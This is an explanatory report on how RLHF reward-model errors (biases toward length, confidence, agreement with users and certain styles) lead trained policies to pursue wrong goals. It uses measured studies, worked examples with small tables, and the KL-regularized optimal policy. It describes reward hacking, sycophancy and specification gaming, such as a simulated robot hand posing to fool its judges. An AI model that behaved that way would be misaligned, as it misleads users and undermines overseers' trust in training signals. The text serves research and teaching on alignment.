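# How a reward model's errors become a trained policy's wrong goal

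## What reward models and policies are, and what counts as a wrong goal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers use it for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a piece of advice is useful. It uses two neural networks. A reward model learns from comparisons between answers to give new answers a numerical score. A policy writes the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. If the scores follow something other than quality, the policy learns to produce that instead.

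Answer length is a well-documented example. In the post that introduced ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) said the model was "often excessively verbose". It attributed this partly to the people who ranked answers for training, who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

The effect is still easy to reproduce. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight chat model, against an off-the-shelf reward model. They tested it on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an automatic judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. After training, the average answer grew from 737 tokens (words or parts of words) to 1,993, and the win rate, corrected for the judge's bias towards length, fell from 40.1 to 33.9 percent.

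On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the same training raised the score from 66.6 to 85.8 and doubled the length of the answers from 1,139 to 2,374 tokens. Li and colleagues also trained a version with a reward that they scaled down for longer answers, and it scored 85.9 with 1,377 tokens. The extra thousand tokens therefore did not raise the score, even though the scoring had no correction for length. The damage varies with the model. For the larger Qwen3-8B, ordinary training doubled the length of the AlpacaEval answers and still raised the length-corrected win rate a little, from 50.2 to 53.5 percent. Training with the scaled-down reward raised it to 55.8 percent with answers no longer than before.

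### From comparisons to a deployed chatbot

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the method into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimizing the policy. The process usually starts with a language model that has already learned from example dialogues to answer a question instead of continuing the text.

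To collect feedback, developers show people two or more answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. For ChatGPT, OpenAI took conversations between its trainers and the chatbot, picked a message at random, sampled several alternatives to it and had the trainers rank them. Some developers now use an AI judge instead of people. The result is a large table of prompts, chosen answers and rejected answers, without the reasons for the choices. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, reports that in Arena Human Preference, a public collection of votes by chatbot users, the chosen answers average 1,055 tokens and the rejected ones 624. Without recorded reasons, these averages can't establish whether the voters liked length itself or the thoroughness that tends to come with it.

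A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and answer into a single number, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Training adjusts the network until the chosen answer in each pair tends to score higher than the rejected one. Developers use a reward model because a policy in training writes far more answers than people could read. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, notes that the judge in preference training is sometimes a human but more often a small network trained to predict human taste.

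In the last step, the policy writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The original comparisons may play no direct part in this step. *Rufus-Air*, for instance, took about 76,000 prompts from a well-known preference dataset but ignored its human labels during training, and got every reward from a reward model that someone else had built. The policy therefore learns from a network's estimate of people's preferences, not directly from the people.

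According to Lambert's RLHF Book, the policy that this training produces is often the model that developers release to users. They usually don't deploy the reward model with it, so nothing scores the answers that users receive. A habit that the policy learned from a scoring error can therefore persist only in the policy's own parameters.

RLHF is now one training stage among several. For mathematics or code, developers can often reward a policy with a program that checks the result, and they keep reward models for open-ended writing and conversation. The *Rufus-Air* team put RLHF last, partly to shorten the time during which the policy could exploit a learned reward. They also penalised long answers because answers had already grown longer during the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful. This happened before the reward model had scored anything in training, so a wordy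 policy is weak evidence against a reward model until someone has checked what its scores favoured.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of a policy's gain in reward came from writing longer answers. It trained a policy to answer open-ended questions, using human comparisons from a dataset called WebGPT, and the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When it compared scores only among answers of similar length, just 2 percent of the gain remained, so nearly all of the apparent improvement had come from the shift to longer answers. On a set of technical questions, about 53 percent remained, though those answers were already close to the length limit before training and had little room to grow.

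### Proxies and unfamiliar inputs

In these experiments, length is a proxy, meaning a feature that goes along with quality in the training data but is not quality itself. Good answers are often longer because they cover more. Confidence can also be a proxy. Casper and colleagues point out that if a language model tends to sound confident when it is correct, a reward model will learn to reward a confident tone and so reinforce it.

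User approval is another proxy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that the company released on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. One of the changes was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. This was its early assessment of several changes made at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

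A proxy does little harm while it is correlated with quality, but the correlation often fails on inputs unlike the training data. Such inputs are called out of distribution, where "distribution" means the range of cases in a dataset and how often each occurs. A network can be highly accurate on familiar inputs and badly wrong on unfamiliar ones, because many different rules fit the familiar cases equally well.

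A policy receives unfamiliar inputs after release, when users ask things unlike any training prompt, but a reward model receives them during training, because the policy produces them. The reward model learned from people's comparisons of an earlier model's answers. As training goes on, the policy's answers become longer, more confident or more flattering than those, and the reward model still has to score them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) calls the answers a policy produces at a given point the "policy-induced distribution", and stresses that developers generally test reward models on a different, fixed set of answers. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a large reasoning model, says its developers found that their reward models favoured longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Tests and corrections before training frequently failed to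 prevent this, so the team monitored length during training and recalibrated the reward models when the policy began to exploit them.

Different reward models can have opposite biases about length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests several of them on school mathematics problems, where an answer can be made longer without becoming less correct. An older model gave padded answers higher scores, while state-of-the-art models could overcorrect and give them lower scores. Both are errors if the aim is to score correctness.

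A reward model's errors are ordinary classification errors. The model receives a text and returns a number, and it has learned to predict which of two answers people will choose. When it scores a padded answer above a better short one, it makes a mistake similar to a spam filter's when it flags a legitimate email. Developers can measure the percentage of such mistakes on a set of comparisons held back from training. A policy, unlike a reward model, takes actions. It writes to people, and in newer systems it also runs code and searches the web. If it confuses length with quality, it will regularly pad its answers.

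### What "goal" means here

Researchers in this area mostly use "goal" to mean what a system's behaviour competently brings about. In this sense, the wordy chatbot can have the goal of writing long answers without wanting to write them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well. This definition doesn't require the system to represent the goal internally or desire it. It also allows the same behaviour to be consistent with several goals at once, and that ambiguity causes most of the difficulty.

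The standard illustration uses CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent (the policy here) on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. Once the agent had become good at the game, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ran past it to the right-hand end, still dodging the obstacles.

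Throughout training, getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end had required exactly the same moves, so the agent would have received the same scores whichever goal it pursued.

Langosco and colleagues separate two kinds of failure in this game. An agent that dies or gets stuck has failed in capability. An agent that misses the coin but arrives safely at the far end has kept its capability and failed in its goal. The goal failure was not complete, since the trained agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would. A goal of running towards a tall wall would explain the same runs as a goal of moving right, and the researchers needed further experiments to favour moving right. They also give a formal criterion, which is whether a goal-directed account of the behaviour predicts it better than a mechanical one. Varying the training by placing the coin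 at random in only 2 percent of the levels greatly reduced the failure.

An agent that competently pursues a wrong goal can do more harm than one that breaks down. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated 3D world that earned points by visiting coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and scored about zero. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and was penalised again and again.

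The wordy chatbot resembles the agent that followed the wrong partner. It still writes fluent, relevant answers, but its goal, in the behavioural sense, has shifted somewhat from useful answers towards long ones.

### Specification gaming or goal misgeneralization

Researchers distinguish two ways a system can come to pursue an unintended goal. Specification gaming is behaviour that scores highly on a reward that was wrong. Casper and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The human judges saw only flat images, and the hand learned to place itself in their line of sight to the object, which looked like a grasp. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations, even though the training feedback was correct. CoinRun is an example, because every reward in training was for reaching the coin.

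The chatbot fits either name, depending on what one takes the feedback to be. If the feedback is the reward model's score, then it was wrong, since long answers scored higher than they deserved, and the policy gamed it. But no developer wrote that reward down. A network inferred it from people's comparisons, which could also count as the feedback. Suppose people had picked the better answer every time, and the better answer merely happened to be longer. The policy would then have learned a wrong goal from correct feedback, much as in CoinRun. OpenAI's 2022 explanation places part of the error earlier, in the trainers' own choices.

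Casper and colleagues distinguish three kinds of problem. Reward models can generalize badly from correctly labelled data, policies can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards, and training the two together causes further problems because each network influences the data the other learns from. Lambert considers it an open question which errors in the process cause the failures that people see.

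The wrong goal can be attributed to the reward model, the policy, or the two together. The case for the reward model is that it learned to give high scores for something that was only coincidentally associated with the preferred responses in the comparisons. The case for the policy is that it alone acts, and it keeps the learned behaviour after the reward model is no longer in use. The third view treats the two networks as a single learning system that takes in comparisons and produces behaviour, and attributes the failure to the whole system.

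## How a reward model comes to score length, confidence and agreement

Most reward models learn from comparisons through a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here y₁ and y₂ are two answers to the same prompt, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 percent, two points to 88 percent and four points to 98 percent.

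To fit the scores, developers minimize a loss, averaged over all the comparisons in the dataset:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points, 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the chosen answer trails by two. Each comparison pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the other's, with a force equal to the probability the model gave to the other answer being chosen. The force is 0.12 if the model gave the chosen answer a probability of 88 percent, and 0.88 if it gave it 12 percent.

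The small extra layer that produces the score is usually linear (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*). It multiplies each number in the language model's internal representation by a weight and adds up the results.

The loss contains no term for quality. It depends only on the difference between the scores in each pair, so the comparisons fix the scores only up to a constant, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. This is harmless, because adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the differences or the predictions. For a few patterns of preference, no set of scores fits. If most people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, no three scores can reproduce the cycle, so the fitted scores are a compromise.

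### Why the comparisons leave the score open

A more serious freedom appears when two features of the answers always vary together. Suppose that a reward model has access to only two features:

score = w_q · quality + w_l · length

In every training pair, the better answer is one unit higher in quality and one unit longer. The annotators judge only quality, with some noise, and choose the better answer 88 percent of the time. The score difference in each pair is w_q + w_l, the sum of the weights on quality and length, and the loss is lowest when this sum equals 2. The table gives the predicted chance that people will choose the better answer for three pairs of weights that sum to 2.

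| Weights (w_q, w_l) | Training pairs, better answer longer | New pair, better answer shorter |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 88% | 88% |
| (1, 1) | 88% | 50% |
| (0, 2) | 88% | 12% |

The weights (2, 0) score quality and the weights (0, 2) score length, yet they have the same loss on the training data. A million more pairs of the same kind wouldn't separate them. Lamparth and colleagues state more generally that preference data leave the reward underdetermined regardless of sample size, and that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from one that matters.

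Since the data don't determine the weights, some other part of the training must. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, typically the sum of their squares. The sum is 4 for (2, 0) and (0, 2) but only 2 for (1, 1), so even a slight penalty is enough to favor (1, 1). The resulting model puts half the total weight on length and does no better than chance when the better answer is shorter. Training in small steps from weights of zero gives the same result even without a penalty, because every pair changes both weights by the same amount.

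The split is even only because of the units chosen. If the longer answer were longer by two units, the smallest weights that fit would be 0.4 for quality and 0.8 for length. Length would then contribute 1.6 of the 2 points, and the prediction for a better answer that was shorter by two units would drop to 23 percent. Real networks don't have such tidy units, but some features are more prominent than others in their internal representations. Length is presumably much easier to extract from a text than the soundness of an argument.

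In principle, counterexamples remove the ambiguity. If the shorter answer were better in just 1 percent of the pairs, and the annotators still judged quality alone, only the weights (2, 0) would minimize the loss. But the weights (1, 1) would raise the average loss very little, from 0.365 to about 0.368. Even the weights (0, 2), which ignore quality, would predict 87.3 percent of the annotators' choices on held-out pairs, compared with 88.1 percent for the correct weights, so a developer who checked only accuracy would hardly notice the difference.

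### Biased annotators, entangled data and unfamiliar answers

In the example, annotators judged only quality. With real data, a reward model can come to score a proxy because annotators favour it, because it correlates with quality in the data, or because the model has to score answers unlike any it learned from. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models*, a survey from a 2023 workshop, sorts the failures into model misspecification, ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralization. This report treats biased annotators as a separate cause because the fault then lies with the annotators rather than the reward model.

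Suppose annotators prefer long answers simply because they are long. A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores then predicts their choices correctly, which is all it was trained to do. The error is in the labels, so a larger network or ten times as many comparisons from the same people would only reproduce that preference more exactly.

Shapira and colleagues work this out for agreement with the user. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and pair answers that endorse the belief with answers that correct it. For each pair they take the log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing answer, which are zero for an even split and positive if annotators usually choose agreement. They prove that, if the annotators' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeing answers get a higher average score than the correcting answers exactly when the average of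 these log-odds is positive.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons without scoring higher on average than the correction. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers each beat the correction 60 percent of the time, while the tenth is a glaring falsehood and wins 1 percent of the time. Agreement wins 54 percent of the comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the agreeing answers score slightly lower on average.

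There is some evidence that people have this bias. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma, Tong and colleagues in which people were more likely to choose a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. An annotator may find the agreeable answer kinder or share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they did not test this.

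They conclude that sycophancy is a feature of the preference distribution rather than a failure of reward modelling. The theorem doesn't prove this on its own, because it assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can represent any set of scores, which excludes the errors that a reward model adds by itself. Their measurements don't prove it either. For each factual question with a mistaken user, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Biased annotators would produce this result, but so would a reward model that had overlearned a weak pattern in good labels.

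*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined how annotators and a reward model each responded to hedging. In preference datasets, it found expressions of doubt in 5.02 percent of rejected texts and 4.47 percent of chosen ones. In pairwise comparisons, annotators preferred hedged texts 9 percent less often than plain ones, but they showed no corresponding preference for emphatic certainty. The reward model also penalized hedging. Unlike the annotators, it clearly penalized emphasis too, with average scores of 4.03 for plain statements and 0.82 for emphatic ones.

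#### When the labels are right

A reward model can also learn a proxy from annotators who don't care about it, as in the two-weight example. To tell this case apart from biased annotation, researchers need to ask people about pairs that differ in little besides the proxy. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to have more of one feature, then rewrite them back, so both versions carried traces of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

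The researchers compared these votes with the scores of four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of the pairs. The correlation between having more of a feature and winning, averaged across the five features, was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model, which means people slightly preferred responses with less of these features, while the reward model tended to score responses with more of them higher.

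Disagreement varied widely around this average. Reward models and people disagreed least about list formatting, on about 15 percent of the pairs. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, annotators had picked the formatted answer 65.5 percent of the time when only one of the two was formatted, so the reward models' preference for lists seems to come largely from people. For jargon and vagueness, the disagreement was above 50 percent. Annotators had picked the answer with jargon just 54.4 percent of the time in the training sample, so the reward models had apparently learned a strong preference from a slight imbalance.

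Flattery falls in between. The reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, but they disagreed with people on about 40 percent of the individual pairs. A reward model can therefore match the overall rate of a human bias without learning when people show it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited their judges through a crowdsourcing site, and different people had labelled the training data. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from differences between the two groups. Those differences alone do not easily explain the result for jargon, because the original labellers also favoured jargon only slightly.

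Proxies also correlate with labels in current test data. *UNMASK* (2026) presents an automatic search for such shortcuts and applies it to RewardBench2, a widely used benchmark for reward models. In the safety questions, every answer with an apologetic refusal was the chosen one. Headings helped predict the chosen answer in the factuality questions, as did a teacherly opening in the mathematics questions. In the Focus section, length and formatting were instead associated with rejected answers. A reward model could get part of its score from these cues if it learned which cue goes with which kind of question.

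Differences between annotators can help identify irrelevant cues. If one annotator responds to quality and length, and another to quality and formatting, they have only quality in common. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove a version of this under several technical conditions. One condition is that no irrelevant feature influences every annotator. If every annotator slightly preferred longer answers, their comparisons couldn't distinguish length from a real component of quality.

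#### When the answers are new

Suppose the answers in the comparisons are 100 to 300 tokens long, and the longer ones are better because the short ones leave things out. A reward model that adds a fixed bonus per token would predict annotators' choices well. It would also add that bonus for every token of a 2,000-token answer, even though no annotator had judged an answer that long.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, defines the "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on answers in the comparison data and on answers from the optimized policy. High accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't limit the size of this gap, and a model with high accuracy may still fail systematically on a subgroup of prompts or for a minority of annotators.

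The source of the error is harder to identify here than with jargon, because the reward model errs only once a policy writes the long answer. The annotators made no errors, and the reward model made none on the answers that existed when its developers trained it.

### Measured biases in current reward models

In an early direct test, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared the scores that reward models gave the same response with a statement of high or low confidence attached. All the models it covered favoured high confidence, to varying degrees. The most systematic recent measurements are in *One Bias After Another*, which tested five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and share a training procedure, but start from different language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B). The Llama-based Skywork model led the RewardBench2 ranking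 at the time. The fourth model, also based on Llama, comes from the research institute AllenAI. The fifth, from 2023, uses DeBERTa, an older and smaller network.

Most of the tests use questions with a known answer. This narrows their scope, but it means that a reward model is clearly wrong when it ranks a wrong answer above a right one. The table gives the main results in percent, except for the hedging column, which is in percentage points.

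| Reward model | Accuracy, correct answer concise | Accuracy, correct answer padded | Loss of accuracy when the correct answer is hedged | Agreement with a user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 24 |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 31 |

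#### Length

For the length test, the researchers had a small language model solve each school mathematics problem in a set 100 times. For each problem, they kept one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one incorrect solution, averaging 184. They then had the same model pad the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model would rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often with or without the padding.

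DeBERTa performed at chance when the solutions had similar lengths, but picked the correct one 83.7 percent of the time when that solution was padded, so the improvement came from length. The four newer models became less accurate when the correct solution was padded. AllenAI's accuracy fell 25 points, to barely above chance. The researchers connect these drops to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbose answers.

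Newer reward models can still favor longer answers to open-ended prompts. When the researchers scored 64 answers to each of several hundred open-ended AlpacaEval prompts, longer answers to the same prompt tended to score slightly higher with all three Skywork models (average correlations between 0.065 and 0.134) and slightly lower with AllenAI's model (−0.061). The same reward model can therefore penalize padding in a mathematical solution and reward length in a piece of advice. Some of that reward may be deserved, because the longer answers may be better, and nobody can hold the quality of open-ended answers fixed as one can for arithmetic.

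#### Confidence

The hedging test compares "The answer is X" with a version that begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The researchers accept that a plain correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one. But a hedged correct answer should score higher than a plain wrong one, and a wrong answer should score higher with a hedge than without.

Accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not. On average, the five models did worst on the mathematics questions, where the Skywork model based on Llama ranked the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one only 26.5 percent of the time. Given a hedged and a plain version of the same wrong answer, it favoured the hedged one 0.7 percent of the time. The one clear exception was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong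 answers, where it favoured the hedged version of a wrong answer 62.6 percent of the time.

The Llama-based Skywork model penalized hedging even on questions it got wrong. Such a penalty might be defensible if it were limited to questions the reward model could answer. Where the model had ranked the answers correctly, it scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged one in 93 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. Where it had ranked them incorrectly, it did so in 87 to 100 percent.

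In a second test, the researchers attached the words "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the correct answer and recorded which label scored best. A well-calibrated reward model would give "high" the top score mainly on the questions it could rank correctly. The correlation between the top-scoring label and correctness was 0.35 for the best model and practically zero for DeBERTa.

#### Agreement

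To measure agreement, the researchers added a user's suggested answer to each question, keeping only questions that the reward model ranked correctly without a suggestion. This test is stricter than those in earlier work on sycophancy, because deferring to the user can be sensible when the model can't identify the correct answer itself. When the suggestion was wrong, the five reward models scored it highest in 24 to 63 percent of cases. Four of them did worst on mathematics. AllenAI's model scored the wrong suggestion highest on 76 percent of the mathematics questions and 27 percent of those in PlausibleQA.

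Agreeing with users is often correct, because users are often right. AllenAI's model endorsed correct suggestions 99.6 percent of the time. On mathematics questions it had got wrong by itself, a correct hint from the user led it to the right answer 96 percent of the time. Agreement is therefore a proxy, like length, and a reward model that relies on it makes errors when the user is wrong.

#### Answer position and writing style

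The researchers moved the correct option through positions A to D in multiple-choice questions and measured how much accuracy varied. The standard deviation ranged from 0.8 points, for the Llama-based Skywork model on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, to 27.7 points for DeBERTa on mathematics. They also listed the options in an ordinary sentence. DeBERTa did better when the correct option came last, while the newer models tended to do better when it came first. On mathematics questions, the Llama-based Skywork model had a 24-point gap between the two positions, although it led the benchmark ranking. Reward models rarely train on multiple-choice questions, so these position effects may come more from extrapolation than from the annotators' choices.

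The test for writing style is more indirect. The researchers took 4,800 answers by 24 language models and calculated how probable each answer was under ten other models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. An answer that is much more probable under one of these models than under the rest is, roughly, written in that model's style. They then correlated this relative probability with the reward.

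The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text in the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. DeBERTa gave lower scores to text in the style of Gemma-2-9B, with a correlation of −0.23. The reward models did not simply favour the style of their own base models, since the smallest Skywork model's scores had a slightly negative correlation with the style of its base.

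This evidence of bias is weaker than that from the other tests, which hold the content fixed. Answers that resemble Qwen2.5's may be better on average. The correlations persisted when the researchers left Qwen2.5 out of the comparison, so the quality of its own answers doesn't explain all of them, but the comparison still doesn't separate quality from style.

### Values inherited from the base model

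The three Skywork models in these tests share a training procedure but differ in how much they penalize hedging and favour agreement. Their base models, which differ in size and family, must account for some of this. The two-weight example shows how a starting point can survive training. Each comparison pushes both weights by the same amount, so training changes their sum but not their difference. After the same comparisons, a model that starts at (−1, 1) ends at (0, 2), and one that starts at (1, −1) ends at (2, 0).

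Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found a similar effect in words about values. They had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but one was based on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

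The pattern held across ten leading open reward models and 54 versions of the question. The researchers used a word list from psychology that separates agency (success, skill, freedom) from communion (love, family, friendship). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The order reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, as expected if the scores reflect a leaning in values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly. The differences were medium-sized by the usual statistical convention.

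The language models already had the same split before any reward training. Llama gave relatively higher probabilities to agency words and Gemma to communion words, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

To isolate the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same comparisons, settings and Bradley-Terry loss. The gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through a run on 77,000 comparisons. In runs with different amounts of data, it took about 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the difference. Reward models based on Qwen leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. A pair of reward models from another group still had a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their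 developers had added a training term that preserves the base model's abilities and perhaps also its leanings.

The experiment shows that a reward model's scores can depend on something no annotator chose. This differs from ranking a wrong sum above a right one, because "Freedom" is not a worse answer than "love". The evidence comes mostly from one-word answers and, in the controlled runs, from models of two to three billion parameters. Using larger models doesn't obviously fix the problem. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the two words across Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models of up to 27 billion, Llama favoured "Freedom" more than Gemma did in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with size.

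## How optimization drives the policy to the reward model's errors

Developers usually train a policy to write high-scoring answers but penalize it for moving too far from where it started. The reference policy is the policy as it was before this training. For each prompt x, the training looks for the policy π that maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y, and the average is over the answers that π generates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), again over the answers that π generates. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as π makes answers that were rare under π_ref more likely. The coefficient β is the penalty per unit of divergence.

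This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that no other policy does as well as π*. Rearranging the formula for π* to isolate the score gives r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x). Substituting this into the objective turns it into β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The choice of policy doesn't affect log Z(x), and KL(π ‖ π*) is never negative and is zero only if π equals π*, so only π* maximizes the objective.

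*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that the solution has the form of Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the scores as the evidence. In this idealized form, training only changes how often the policy gives each answer it could already give. For any two answers, each point of difference in score multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one by e^(1/β), which is about 1.6 at β = 2, 2.7 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 0.5.

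### An example with four answers

Suppose a policy can give only four answers to a prompt. Two are short and two are long, and one of each length is wrong. The reward model has learned to favour length and confidence, so it gives the highest score to the long wrong answer, which sounds confident. The table shows how often the reference policy gives each answer, and how often the optimal policy does at three values of β.

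| | Reference policy | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and right (score 1) | 50% | 51% | 42% | 12% |
| Short and wrong (score 0) | 40% | 25% | 12% | 1% |
| Long and right (score 2) | 4% | 7% | 9% | 7% |
| Long, confident and wrong (score 3) | 6% | 17% | 37% | 79% |
| **All right answers** | 54% | 58% | 51% | 19% |
| Average score | 0.76 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 2.65 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 1.88 |
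| Right answer scores above wrong one | 87% | 60% | 25% | 2% |

The reward model looks accurate on the reference policy's answers. Given a right and a wrong answer drawn from that policy, it scores the right one higher 87 percent of the time. It fails only when the wrong answer is the long one, and most of the wrong answers are short.

A little optimization raises the share of right answers from 54 percent to a peak of about 58 percent near β = 2.2. With further optimization, the share falls to 51 percent at β = 1 and 19 percent at β = 0.5, while the average score keeps rising.

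The turn happens because, as the penalty weakens, an answer becomes more common if its score is above the policy's current average and rarer if it is below. The average starts at 0.76, so the short right answer, which scores 1, and both long answers become more common at first, and only the short wrong answer becomes rarer. Once the average passes 1, the short right answer becomes rarer too. At β = 0.5 the average is above 2, and even the long right answer is becoming rarer.

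A single wrong score causes all of this damage. If the long wrong answer had a score of 0, like the short wrong one, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 would be right 93 percent of the time.

### Why the reward model gets worse as the policy trains

The last row of the table gives the reward model's accuracy on pairs of right and wrong answers from each policy. It drops from 87 percent to 2 percent because the answers change, while the reward model stays the same. The policy gives more of the answers that score highly, including those the reward model scores highly by mistake.

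*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this shift as an exponential reweighting of the reference policy. An error on a given answer counts exp(r/β)/Z times as much after training as before. For the long wrong answer at β = 0.5, this factor is about 13. A test on a fixed set of the reference policy's answers still gives the error its weight from before training.

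In the example, more comparisons would solve the problem, because 6 percent of the reference policy's answers are long and wrong, and annotators would soon have marked many of them down. In practice, the overrated answers may be far rarer. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons may not be enough if the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly. The reward model that best fits the reference policy's answers is then generally not the one that best fits the answers of a policy in training. For instance, a reward model that can only add a fixed bonus per token needs a positive bonus if the answers are too short and a negative one if they are too long. If the reference policy's answers are too short and training makes them too long, unlimited data from the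 reference policy would still produce a positive bonus.

Actual training also differs from the formula for π* because no algorithm can go through every possible answer. The policy learns from a sample of answers, and the changes carry over to other prompts because the same parameters produce all the answers. This may favour exploiting errors over learning skills. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies policies that learn mathematics from an AI judge. It reports that when policies trained on a random fifth of the questions, the reward on those questions rose faster. The paper suggests this may be because a judge's exploitable errors are much the same for every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. A confident tone, for example, might raise the reward on every question. This explanation is an intuition that the paper didn't test separately.

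### The rise and fall of true quality

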